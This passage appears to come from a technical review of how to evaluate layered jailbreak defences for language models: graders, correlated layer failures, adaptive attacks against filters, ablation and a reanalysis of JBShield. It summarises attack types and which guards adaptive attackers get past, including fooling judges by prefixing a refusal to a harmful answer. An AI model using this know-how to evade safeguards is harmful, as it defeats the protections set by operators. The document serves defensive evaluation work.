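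Most of the defences had little effect on scores in tests of mathematics, logic and factual questions. Aligner did worst because its rewriting sometimes spoiled correct answers. Circuit Breakers lost only a little accuracy, but these questions are very different from the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts on which Wertheizer and colleagues found so much garbled text. Xu and colleagues warn that a trivial defence could score well by always giving safe but uninformative answers.

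### When the grader is wrong

All these figures depend on the grader. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automated graders the same 1,040 responses to one kind of attack on two Llama models. One of the researchers had also labelled every response under a written guideline and found 48 to be harmful. The table shows four of the graders:

| Grader | Harmful answers missed | Other answers counted as harmful | Attack success rate |
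|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.6% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation found only 13 of the 48 harmful answers, yet its overall rate is closer to the human one than Llama Guard 3's because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Such cancellation can hide errors in one of the Security Cube's measures for graders, the gap between the attack success rates that a grader and people report. In Xu and colleagues' test on 300 labelled items, this gap was 0.34 percentage points for a system of several cooperating language models and 8.33 points for Llama Guard. The system of several models also had an F1 of 0.99, so its small gap didn't come from errors cancelling out, but it used 18 times as many tokens.

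The choice of grader can change which model looks safer. The HarmBench classifier put the attack success rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation put it at 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference between the two models. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of what is harmful, such as whether an absurd fake news story counts. The cut-off also affects the success rate. When a grader scored the responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

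Mitigation steps produce unusual outputs that are hard to grade. In a test by Wertheizer and colleagues, WildGuard misclassified 71 of 100 garbled outputs as harmful. In the invented example above, the same error would add about 15 false successes to the 9 real ones among the flagged jailbreaks, raising the measured failure rate from 5% to 13%. Wertheizer and colleagues then filtered out garbled text before grading. This eliminated the errors, but that was guaranteed because the filter included the same gibberish detector that had picked out the 100 samples.

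A grader can also mistake a harmful answer for a safe one. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested graders on 596 outputs that people had labelled. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, but three general language models caught between 6% and 65%. Adding a refusal sentence to the start of a harmful answer changed these models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. Steering towards refusal could produce this kind of output, with an apology followed by the full harmful answer, so a tester should read some of the apparent refusals to the end.

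A language model used as a grader may refuse to judge a harmful text. If the software records a missing verdict as "safe", the defence looks better than it is. Evaluators should count missing verdicts separately and have a person grade those outputs.

When successes are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can dominate the result. Let *r* be the true attack success rate, *s* the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and *f* the share of safe outputs that it calls harmful. The measured rate is then:

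measured rate = *s* · *r* + *f* · (1 − *r*)

With a true rate of 1%, a grader that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones would report 0.90% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%. More than two thirds of the reported successes would be mistakes. If the tester knows *s* and *f*, the formula can be turned round:

*r* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This recovers the true 1%, but the result is very sensitive to *f*. If the tester thought *f* was 1%, the corrected rate would be 2.1%. Estimating a 2% false alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 safe outputs labelled by people, so it may be easier to have people check every reported success and a random sample of the rest.

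Wertheizer and colleagues tested models with and without their defence, then manually checked the successful attacks reported by an automated grader and looked for harmful answers it had missed. For one model, Qwen 1.5 14B, the attack success rate fell from 2.03% to 0.50% according to the grader, which suggests the defence stopped three quarters of successful attacks. After the human corrections, the drop was only from 1.14% to 0.95%, or about a sixth.

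The labelled sample should come from the defended model as well as the undefended one, because a grader that does well on ordinary outputs may do badly on steered or rewritten ones. At least two people should label it under a written definition of harm, without knowing which system produced each output. When most outputs are safe, simple agreement is misleading for the same reason that accuracy is misleading for a detector. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

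κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, two people agreed with the automated grader on 94.8% of outputs. The kappa was 0.90, where a grader that labels every output safe scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The grader's few mistakes all made the attacks look more successful than they were.

Running several graders can show where human labels are most useful. Wan and colleagues' eight graders all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 harmful answers, so a person could have found four fifths of the harmful answers by reading only those 112 responses, about a tenth of the total.

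## Testing the assembled system

For a gated system, the weighted average given earlier correctly combines separate measurements of the detector and the mitigation step only if the prompts stay the same and the builder has measured the mitigation step on exactly the prompts that the detector flags. Many systems have more than two layers, and the layers may miss the same attacks. One layer can also change what another receives. For example, a step that rewrites prompts may remove the odd wording that a later detector relies on. An attacker who faces the whole system will also look for prompts that beat all of it, and these may not resemble the prompts that beat any one part.

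### Two layers and one prompt

Suppose two layers check every prompt and either can block it. Layer 1 misses a share *p*₁ of attacks and layer 2 misses a share *p*₂. The share that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if they tend to fall on the same attacks, and negative if they tend to fall on different ones. The formula is exact because the chance that any two yes-or-no events both happen is the product of their chances plus their covariance. The second term is that covariance written in terms of *ρ*.

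If layer 1 misses 10% of attacks and layer 2 misses 20%, the product is 2% and the square root is 12%:

| Correlation | Calculation | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% + 0 × 12% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2% + 0.5 × 12% | 8% |
| 0.67 | 2% + 0.67 × 12% | 10% |

If the two layers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, four times as many attacks get through as the builder would expect from multiplying the miss rates. Layer 2 still helps a little, since layer 1 alone would let through 10% of attacks. At a correlation of 0.67, the highest possible with these miss rates, layer 2 catches nothing that layer 1 misses.

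The formula comes from research on redundant systems, which have spare components in case one fails. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that different versions of a program cannot be assumed to fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the same mathematics to pairs of intrusion detectors, which look for attacks on computer networks. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared correlation with nine other measures of how differently classifiers err, and ended up doubting that such measures help much in building a combination of classifiers.

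Layers can have correlated misses even if they have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of all attacks are easy and neither layer misses any of them. The other half are hard, and each layer independently misses 40% of those. Each layer then misses 20% of all attacks, and multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 4% get past both layers. In fact, 16% of the hard attacks get past both, which is 8% of all attacks.

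Layers with different weaknesses can catch each other's misses. If layer 1 misses only attacks in foreign languages and layer 2 misses only attacks in English, nothing gets past both. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring each detector separately for each type of attack, because an average over all attacks can't show whether two detectors complement each other.

Luo and Han, whose input and output guards seemed to miss some of the same attacks, also tested a perplexity filter with Prompt Guard, two defences that seem to have different weaknesses. Alone, the filter left 81% of successful attacks in place and Prompt Guard left 46%, so the pair would leave about 37% if their misses were independent. Together they left 30%, perhaps because the perplexity filter catches gibberish that Prompt Guard misses.

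*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safety checks miss the same dangerous actions by AI agents. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. Both judges missed the same 5.2% of actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, giving a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed rules that match patterns in text missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

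Improving one layer didn't always improve the combination. Extra rules for cloud services cut the miss rate of the rule layer by itself by a fifth, but three judges with the extended rules let through the same actions as three judges with the original rules. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions by itself, but it caught a few that the judges had let through. The tests didn't include attackers who adapted to these checks, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

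Cunningham and colleagues found a similar pattern in Anthropic's jailbreak detectors. They tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's hidden states. A probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did. A probe combined with a small classifier also outperformed a group of separate classifiers that used more compute.

### Seven layers around two older models

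Alotaibi and Ahmed studied a seven-layer system under attack from someone who knows the defence. They used two open models from 2023, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, and applied the layers in this order:

1. A filter that flags prompts containing improbable stretches of text.
2. A simple statistic that flags unusual tokens.
3. A probe that reads the hidden states in the middle of the model.
4. A probe that reads them at an early layer.
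5. A guard model with 8 billion parameters, which checks the prompt and the response.
6. A standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse.
7. An aggregator that works like SmoothLLM: the model answers several altered copies of the prompt, and the aggregator returns a response from the majority.

They set the thresholds of the two text filters and the two probes so that each would block about 1% of ordinary instructions. They then attacked each layer by itself with 100 harmful requests and repeated the whole attack three times.

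The share of prompts that a layer blocked depended heavily on the type of attack. These are the results for Vicuna:

| Layer | Plain harmful requests | Requests with a gibberish string | Fluent prompts from an adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Unusual-token statistic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 0% |
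| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The improbable-text filter would have seemed perfect to a tester who tried only the gibberish string. The middle-layer probe blocked none of the adaptive prompts, though a tester who tried only plain requests might have relied on it. The early-layer probe distinguished two collections of harmless prompts better than it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it was probably responding mostly to topic.

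On Llama 2, the defence layers that read only the text had the same block rates, but the middle-layer probe blocked 49% of the adaptive prompts. As in the earlier Llama 2 test, hardly any of these would have worked anyway.

With no defence, the adaptive search got harmful answers from Vicuna on 74% of attempts. The guard model cut this to 3% and the aggregator to 65%. With any one of the other five layers, the rate was between 72% and 75%, which Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't distinguish from the rate with no defence.

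The guard model did much worse against a second kind of attack, in which another language model rewrote the requests. This attack tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, while the original search tried 720, yet it succeeded on 19% of attempts against the guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the other 81% still failed. But the second attack succeeded on only 22% of attempts against the undefended model, so the guard had hardly reduced its success. (In the main test, attacks on each layer started from the prompts that the attack on the undefended model had ended with. If the second attack did the same, this comparison somewhat understates the guard's benefit.)

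### Do the layers fail together?

An attacker may need a different prompt to beat each layer, even when asking for the same harmful thing. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore separate three quantities that researchers often confuse:

| What the tester measures | How | What it tells a builder |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the same requests are vulnerable | Attack each layer separately, with prompts developed for that layer | Which harmful requests an attacker can get past each layer |
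| Whether the layers miss the same prompts | Send identical prompts to every layer | The correlation in the formula above |
| Whether the whole system fails | Attack all the layers together | What an attacker can achieve in practice |

For the first row of the table, the researchers compared the requests that succeeded against each pair of layers. Without the guard model, the correlations on Vicuna ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These may not show that the layers share weaknesses, because the search involves chance and its results correlate about as well with no layers at all. In three runs on the undefended model, the successes in different runs had an average correlation of 0.62.

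Only five of the 15 pairs exceeded that figure, and the largest excess was 0.026, well within the noise. Most of the agreement between layers arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the defence. Allowing for this reduced the average correlation between layers from 0.585 to 0.171.

Two runs aren't enough for this control. On Llama 2, the first two runs on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.50, and no pair of layers exceeded it. Adding a third run lowered the average correlation to 0.30, and eight pairs exceeded that. Because the results varied so much, the comparison on Llama 2 was inconclusive.

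To find out whether the layers miss the same prompts, the researchers gathered 800 prompts from their attacks on Vicuna and sent them all to every layer. Neither the improbable-text filter nor the early-layer probe blocked any of them, so both reproduced the undefended model's results. The two layers therefore had a correlation of exactly 1, which could be mistaken for a sign that they had identical weaknesses. A tester can spot this by including the undefended model in the comparison.

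### The whole system under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the assembled system. They also tested a version without the guard model, because that model blocked so much that it hid the effect of the other layers. The prediction in this table is the share of attempts that succeeded against every layer when the layers were tested separately.

| System around Vicuna | Predicted from the parts | Best single layer | Measured attack success |
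|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Multiplying the six layers' separate rates would have given a prediction of about 14%. The more careful prediction of 47% was still too low. It implied an improvement of 17 percentage points over the best single layer, but the actual improvement was 7. The researchers also attacked four pairs of layers, and none of the pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. With all seven layers, too few attacks succeeded to show any difference between the prediction and the result.

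Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers, but chance in the search could explain much of it. Each run on the undefended Vicuna succeeded on about 74% of requests, and the runs had a correlation of 0.62. The formula gives the share of requests on which two such runs would both succeed:

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

A prediction made this way would be 7 points too low even with no layers to interact. The pair of text filters showed a similar gap (72% measured, 65% predicted), although they blocked almost none of the attack's prompts. Whatever causes the gap, a builder who relied on the prediction would have overestimated the system's safety.

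Interactions between layers are much clearer in the results for harmless prompts, where no search adds chance variation. When the researchers tested the layers one at a time, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone, and the result was the same in all three repeats. The refusal instruction and the aggregator both affect how the model answers, and together they seem to cause refusals that neither causes alone. On 400 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from OR-Bench, the expected refusal rate based on the separate layers was 90%, but the assembled system refused all but two prompts.

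The middle-layer probe alone blocked 26% of the 100 harmless test prompts, but only about 2% of the ordinary instructions used to set its threshold.

### Grader checks and limits

The language model used as a grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. Another grader judged 167 of these harmful. Counting every missing verdict as safe would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 points for most layers.

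The main grader also judged the same responses repeatedly, and two verdicts on the same response disagreed 4.7% of the time. One of the researchers then labelled 618 responses, most of them difficult for the grader, without seeing the grades or knowing which layer was in place. The researcher labelled 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 for the automated graders. Replacing the automated grades with the human labels raised attack success by at most 6 points for any layer. A change of that size matters for small differences between layers, but not for the difference between 74% and 3%.

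The choice of models limits the results more seriously. Almost any working layer has something to stop on Vicuna, which refuses very little, but Llama 2 refuses so much that a layer's effect is hard to measure. The adaptive search succeeded on only 15% of attempts against the undefended Llama 2, and on none of 300 attempts against all seven layers. Even if those 300 attempts were independent, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1%. The seven-layer system also refused all 500 harmless prompts, so it would be of no practical use.

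Without the guard model, attacks on the six-layer system around Llama 2 succeeded 6.3% of the time. The best single layer let through 5.3%. The rate predicted from the individual layers was 1.3%, so the prediction was too optimistic for both models. But both models are small and old, and the researchers tested single prompts against one set of layers in one order. Putting the same layers in a different order would create a different system, and the 57% and 83% figures are weak evidence about a current commercial one.

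The tests on Llama 2 also had a misleading baseline. Attacks on the aggregator succeeded on 50% of attempts, more than three times the rate for the undefended model, so the defence appeared to make the model much more vulnerable. The researchers then sent the undefended model the prompts from one run against the aggregator. These prompts succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 53% against the aggregator. Most of the apparent harm arose because the original attack on the undefended model had failed to find the best prompts. A tester can catch this by also sending the undefended model every prompt that works on the defended system.

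### Published attacks against a full pipeline

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, a study led by researchers at the CISPA centre in Germany, reports more encouraging results. The researchers sent ten published attacks through an input filter, a model and an output filter, usually using the same filter for both checks. They tested 417 harmful requests, seven models and six filters, including Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and the reasoning model o3. In the main test, the attacks were not adapted to the filters.

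These are some of the results for Mistral 7B, a small open model:

| Attack | Success with no filter | Past OpenAI's filter | Past Llama Guard | Past o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that a language model refines | 98% | 28% | 8% | 1% |
| Rewritten requests inside a scenario | 85% | 25% | 7% | 2% |
| Requests disguised as code | 42% | 64% | 20% | 0% |

The last three columns are pass rates for the two checks together, not attack success rates. The share of requests disguised as code that got past OpenAI's filter (64%) can therefore be higher than the share that worked on the undefended model (42%).

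The study concludes that nearly every attack it tested could be detected by at least one filter, but a builder has to choose a filter before knowing which attack will come. Prompt Guard was one of the most successful filters in the study, but it flagged every harmless request in a separate test. In that test, Llama Guard detected 96% of undisguised harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless ones, while o3 detected 99% and wrongly flagged 14%, at a cost of about one cent per check.

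The researchers then allowed one attack to adapt to OpenAI's filter:

| Test on Mistral 7B | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No filter | 97.6% |
| Filter, attack not adapted | 28.4% |
| Filter, attack adapted | 88.3% |

The filter stopped about 70% of otherwise successful attacks when the attacker ignored it, but only about 10% when the attacker took it into account. Adapting to the filter increased the average number of rounds per attack from 2.0 to 3.4. The researchers conclude that filters meaningfully increase the effort a jailbreak takes, but 1.4 extra rounds would add little work for an attacker with an automated tool.

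Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacks took account of the defence from the start, which explains much of the difference between their results and this study's. Where neither study's attacker adapted to the defence, both found that some filters stopped a particular attack almost completely. The choice of filter also matters, since the guard model in front of Vicuna resisted one adaptive attack well and another badly. A builder reading a favourable result for a whole pipeline should therefore check whether the attacker knew about the filters and how many kinds of attack the researchers tried.

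### Removing one part at a time

Testers often measure what a layer contributes by switching it off and running the test again. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, looked at 19 layered defences against prompt injection and found that 16 had been tested by removing or isolating parts to measure their contributions. Only one evaluation fully explained what happened to the inputs that the missing part would have handled.

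The effect of switching off a component can depend on how the system then handles the inputs that component would have received. BARBICAN screens the commands that an AI agent sends to other software, and passes borderline inputs to a classifier. In a test by BARBICAN's developers, the classifier received 7,453 of the 25,000 prompts. Switching it off changed as few as 12 decisions or as many as 674, depending on what the system did with those prompts instead.

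Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then left the classifier in place but replaced its verdicts with a fixed answer. A "harmless" verdict could release only 152 inputs, because the system blocked most borderline inputs regardless of the verdict. All 152 were attacks, so the classifier could not correct any false alarms. Replacing it with a much stronger classifier made very little difference. A builder who saw only the figure of 674 might have put a lot of effort into improving a part that had almost no influence on the system.

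The same ambiguity arises with a gated mitigation step. "Removing the detector" could mean that the mitigation step never runs or that it always runs. "Removing the mitigation step" could mean that flagged prompts get the model's ordinary answer or a fixed refusal. It's clearer to replace each part with a fixed behaviour and to say which one. For the earlier example, in which 125 of 1,000 jailbreaks succeeded against the gated system, the results would be:

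| Version of the system | Attack success | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.5% | Gated mitigation |
| Detector never flags | 80% | Undefended model |
| Detector always flags | 5% | Forced-on test |
| Flagged prompts get a fixed refusal | 8% | Hard block |

On the same assumptions, using the mitigation step instead of a hard block adds 4.5 percentage points, and the detector's misses add 7.5. Running harmless requests through the same four versions shows how many usable answers the builder gets in return.

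Removing only one part at a time can make useful layers look useless. If two detectors catch the same attacks, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both may let those attacks through. A tester who finds two apparently useless layers should remove them together before deciding to drop either. Testing layers separately can also mislead a builder who is choosing them for a new system. Luo and Han picked the best defences for each stage and then combined the stages. They acknowledge that this could overlook a strong combination whose parts look weak separately.

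### A procedure for testing the whole

A full test can go through these steps:

1. Fix the model, the layers, their order and their thresholds. A change to any of them means that the tester has to repeat the later steps.
2. Attack the undefended model at least three times, to establish the baseline and to see how much the results vary by chance.
3. Test each part alone on harmful and harmless prompts.
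4. Replace each part with a fixed behaviour, and send the same prompts through every version.
5. Attack the complete system with an attacker who knows the defence. Count a success only if a harmful answer reaches the user.
6. Send the successful prompts from step 5 to the undefended model, and to the versions from step 4.
7. Send harmless prompts through the complete system.

Using identical prompts in step 4 allows a fair comparison between versions, but prompts developed against one version may be unusually weak against another. The new attack on the complete system in step 5 shows what a determined attacker can achieve, but not which part of the defence failed. The tester can find that out by recording, for each successful attack, whether the detector flagged the prompt.

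An attacker who knows the defence may have the complete code and every threshold, or may know only the general design and see which prompts the system refuses. Results can differ greatly between these two attackers, so the tester should state which one the test assumed. Either attacker still has to both evade the detector and get a harmful answer.

A system that adds more stages or keeps a record of earlier prompts still needs to be tested as a whole. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that defeated a staged pipeline of safeguards in a research setting. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences that use the prompt history stopped standard attacks in a research setting but failed against adapted ones.

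The tester should use at least two quite different kinds of attack. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had used only the original search, they would have reported that the guard model let through 3% of attempts, and a builder might have kept the guard and dropped everything else. The tester should also report the number of attempts, as in "no successful attack in 300 attempts", rather than "an attack success rate of zero", which no test can show.

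Evaluators also need to settle the scoring rules before the test starts, particularly for systems that send some prompts to a human reviewer. In the tests of agent actions, Yang found that counting these cases as missed instead of caught reversed five of the conclusions. The right choice depends on whether a reviewer will be there to stop the action.

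## A worked case: JBShield's detector and mitigation step

JBShield, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, has a detector and a gated mitigation step. They reported an average F1 of 0.94 for the detector and a drop in attack success from 61% to 2% with the mitigation step. In May 2026, Derya and Sunar retested JBShield with a stronger adaptive attacker, and it performed much worse. The published figures are detailed enough to check what each score measures.

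### Two directions from 90 prompts

JBShield uses two directions in the model's hidden states. The "toxic" direction runs from harmless prompts towards harmful ones, and the "jailbreak" direction runs from plain harmful requests towards disguised ones. The theory is that the model still recognises the harm in a disguised request, but something in the disguise makes it comply anyway.

The preparation takes 30 harmless prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 jailbreaks made with one kind of attack:

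1. Pair each harmful prompt with a random harmless one, and record the hidden state of the last token of each prompt at every layer.
2. Calculate the average cosine similarity within the pairs at each layer, and choose the layer where it is lowest. The two kinds of prompt differ most there.
3. At that layer, subtract the harmless hidden state from the harmful one in each pair. This gives 30 differences, *d*₁ to *d*₃₀.
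4. Find the direction *v* of length 1 that makes the sum of the squares (*d*ᵢ · *v*)² as large as possible. This is the toxic direction, *v*ₜ.
5. Repeat the steps with jailbreaks and harmful prompts to get the jailbreak direction, *v*ⱼ, which may come from a different layer.

To interpret the directions, Zhang and colleagues looked for the words in the model's vocabulary that best matched each one. For plain harmful requests to the open model Mistral 7B, the toxic direction matched words such as "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak direction for several attacks matched "sure" and "yes". Other matches were meaningless fragments, so the theory fits some attacks better than others.

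The detector gives each new prompt two scores:

*s*ₜ = cos(*h* − average harmless state, *v*ₜ)

*s*ⱼ = cos(*h* − average harmful state, *v*ⱼ)

Each *h* is the prompt's hidden state at the layer chosen for that direction. The detector flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. A plain request for the house sauce recipe should have a high toxic score and a low jailbreak score, so the detector leaves it to the model's trained refusals. The drama student's kitchen scene should have a low toxic score and a high jailbreak score, so the detector shouldn't flag it either.

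JBShield sets each threshold at the value that maximizes Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. The toxic threshold separates harmful from harmless calibration prompts, and the jailbreak threshold separates jailbreaks from harmful prompts. A threshold with a 95% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate has a J of 0.85, so it would be chosen over one with rates of 80% and 1%, which has a J of 0.79. Maximizing J is a poor way to choose a threshold for real traffic, where harmless requests vastly outnumber jailbreaks. The calibration prompts also define the directions, so results on those prompts probably overstate how well the thresholds work.

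The mitigation step uses the same two directions. At the toxic layer it adds *δ*ₜ*v*ₜ to the hidden states, and at the jailbreak layer it subtracts *δ*ⱼ*v*ⱼ. The strengths come from the calibration prompts:

*δ*ₜ = average of *h* · *v*ₜ for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

*δ*ⱼ = average of *h* · *v*ⱼ for jailbreaks − average for harmful prompts

If harmful prompts average 9 along the toxic direction and harmless ones average 2, the step adds 7 times *v*ₜ. This should strengthen the model's representation of the harm while weakening the effect of the disguise. The adjustment strengths stay fixed while the model generates its response, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation because the text keeps changing.

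### The reported scores

The tests covered nine attacks on five open models: Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues collected 850 harmless prompts, 850 harmful ones and 32,600 jailbreaks. The table averages their results over the five models:

| Attack | Detector "accuracy" | Detector F1 | Attack success, undefended | Attack success with JBShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
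| Jailbreaks shared online | 0.88 | 0.89 | 36% | 6% |
| Optimised gibberish | 0.94 | 0.95 | 74% | 11% |
| Template with a searched-for string | 0.98 | 0.98 | 84% | 2% |
| Automatically evolved templates | 0.98 | 0.98 | 84% | 0% |
| Prompts refined by a language model | 0.87 | 0.90 | 60% | 2% |
| Requests split into parts | 0.94 | 0.94 | 67% | 1% |
| Indirect clues | 0.96 | 0.90 | 86% | 0% |
| Requests in Zulu | 0.97 | 0.97 | 25% | 1% |
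| Encoded requests | 0.98 | 0.98 | 29% | 0% |

The overall attack success rate with JBShield is 2.6%, which Zhang and colleagues report as 2%. Mistral accounts for nearly three quarters of the remaining attack success, with an average rate of 9.6%, compared with 0.2% on Vicuna 13B and both Llama models.

The detector's scores come from a favourable test, because Zhang and colleagues calibrated it separately for each attack they tested, using 30 examples of that attack. Derya and Sunar point out that this assumes the defender knows which kind of attack is coming. The comparison with Llama Guard, which had an average F1 of 0.75, is somewhat unfair because Llama Guard was not tuned on examples of each attack.

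Zhang and colleagues also calibrated the detector on one attack and tested it on others, using Mistral. In most cases accuracy stayed above 0.84 and F1 above 0.86, which suggests that the attacks have much in common. However, F1 for indirect clues fell below 0.2.

More calibration prompts didn't always help. On Mistral, accuracy on jailbreaks shared online fell from 0.90 with 10 calibration prompts per class to 0.81 with 50. For prompts refined by a language model, it rose from 0.55 with 10 to 0.84 with 30. Zhang and colleagues chose 30 as a compromise after seeing these results, then reported the same results for 30 in their main table. A stricter test would have used separate prompts to choose the number.

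### What the accuracy column measures

Zhang and colleagues say they tested the detector on equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. A detector that flags nothing should have an accuracy of 50% on such a set. But the table gives an accuracy of 0.00 for several rival detectors. By the usual definition of accuracy, those detectors would have had to flag every harmless prompt and miss every jailbreak.

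One of JBShield's own results is also impossible under the usual definition. For prompts refined by a language model on Llama 3, its accuracy is 0.77 and its F1 is 0.86. On a balanced set, an accuracy of 0.77 allows an F1 of at most 0.81.

These results make sense if "accuracy" is the detection rate. For example, Llama Guard's scores for all nine attacks on Mistral match, within rounding, those of a detector with no false alarms. Derya and Sunar also treat the column as detection rates.

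The false positive rate *f* can then be calculated from the detection rate *T* and the F1. On a balanced set:

F1 = 2*T* / (1 + *T* + *f*)

*f* = 2*T*/F1 − 1 − *T*

On Mistral, *T* is 0.84 and F1 is 0.86 for jailbreaks shared online, which gives a false positive rate of about 11%. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 13%. For requests split into parts, it is about 23%. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, so a hard block with that calibration would refuse nearly one ordinary request in four.

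A builder who doesn't know which attack to expect could run all nine calibrations and flag a prompt if any of them detects an attack. On Mistral, the implied false positive rates add up to about 55%, and the highest is 23%, so the combined detector would wrongly flag between 23% and 55% of ordinary requests. Using a single calibration for all attacks would cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

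The calculation doesn't work for every result. With 10 calibration prompts, JBShield scored an accuracy of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.18 on prompts refined by a language model. The 0.55 could be ordinary accuracy, but it can't be a detection rate on a balanced set. The result for indirect clues in the test across attacks fits neither interpretation. There were only 50 of these prompts per model, and 30 were used for calibration, so Zhang and colleagues may have compared the remaining 20 with a much larger number of harmless prompts. On Vicuna 13B, the scores for indirect clues imply a false positive rate of 67% if the set was balanced, but less than 2% if it contained 20 jailbreaks and 820 harmless prompts.

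The definition of accuracy matters when comparing results. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.85 for JBShield on two Qwen models, and 0.87 and 0.88 on a third. On a balanced test set, the first pair of scores would imply a false positive rate of 23% to 35% if "accuracy" has its usual meaning, but 10% to 14% if it again means the detection rate.

Zhang and colleagues measured false positives directly on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The rates were 6% on Mistral, 4% on Vicuna 7B and zero on the other three models. These figures can't be compared directly with the 11% and 23%, because the detector has a different calibration for each attack and they give only one rate per model.

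Another test of JBShield is closer to the drama student's request. It used 850 jailbreak prompts in which the harmful content had been replaced with something harmless, but the disguise remained. JBShield wrongly flagged 3% of these on Llama 2, 7% on Llama 3 and 9% on Vicuna 7B, but 81% on both Mistral and Vicuna 13B. On those two models, the disguise alone was usually enough to trigger both signals.

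### Which prompts the mitigation step faced

The detector and the mitigation step were not tested on the same prompts. According to the instructions Zhang and colleagues published with their code, the mitigation test used 50 prompts per attack. For four attacks (jailbreaks shared online, indirect clues, requests in Zulu and encoded requests), they drew these prompts from the existing collection. For the other five, they ran each attack again against the defended model.

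The two sets of scores are hard to combine because the second comes from running the attacks again, which produced new prompts. On Mistral, the detector caught 97% of the original gibberish prompts, but 36% of the new ones succeeded against JBShield. The new prompts may have escaped the detector more often, or the detector may have flagged them and the mitigation step failed. Recording which successful prompts the detector flagged would have distinguished these explanations.

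The evidence is better for jailbreaks shared online, because both tests drew on the same collection. On Mistral, the detector missed 16% of these prompts, but 24% succeeded with JBShield in place. If the detection rate was the same in both tests, at least 8% of the prompts got a harmful answer despite being flagged. That is only about 4 prompts out of 50, and the grader was weak on this attack, with an F1 of 0.67 against human labels on Mistral.

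If the mitigation step runs only on prompts the detector flags, the detector's misses limit how far mitigation can lower the attack success rate. Suppose a share *U* of the attacks work on the undefended model and the detector catches a share *T* of all attacks. Even if every attack it catches would otherwise have worked, at least *U* − *T* of the attacks still succeed. The earlier estimate, *U*(1 − *T*), assumes that the detector catches working and failing attacks equally often.

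Indirect clues on Llama 2 are the clearest case. They worked on the undefended model 95% of the time, and the detector caught 81%. The floor is therefore 14%, or 18% with the second formula, but the reported attack success rate is zero. A 95% rate can't come from 50 prompts, so the test probably used the 20 left over from calibration, of which 19 would have worked. If the true success rate with JBShield was 14%, a test of 20 prompts would show no successes about 5% of the time, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation.

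The next table applies *U*(1 − *T*) to each attack and averages the results. This estimates the attack success rate if every prompt the detector flags were blocked. A mitigation step that acts only on flagged prompts could at best match that rate.

| Model | Undefended | Hard block, estimated | JBShield, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 69.2% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
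| Vicuna 13B | 64.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
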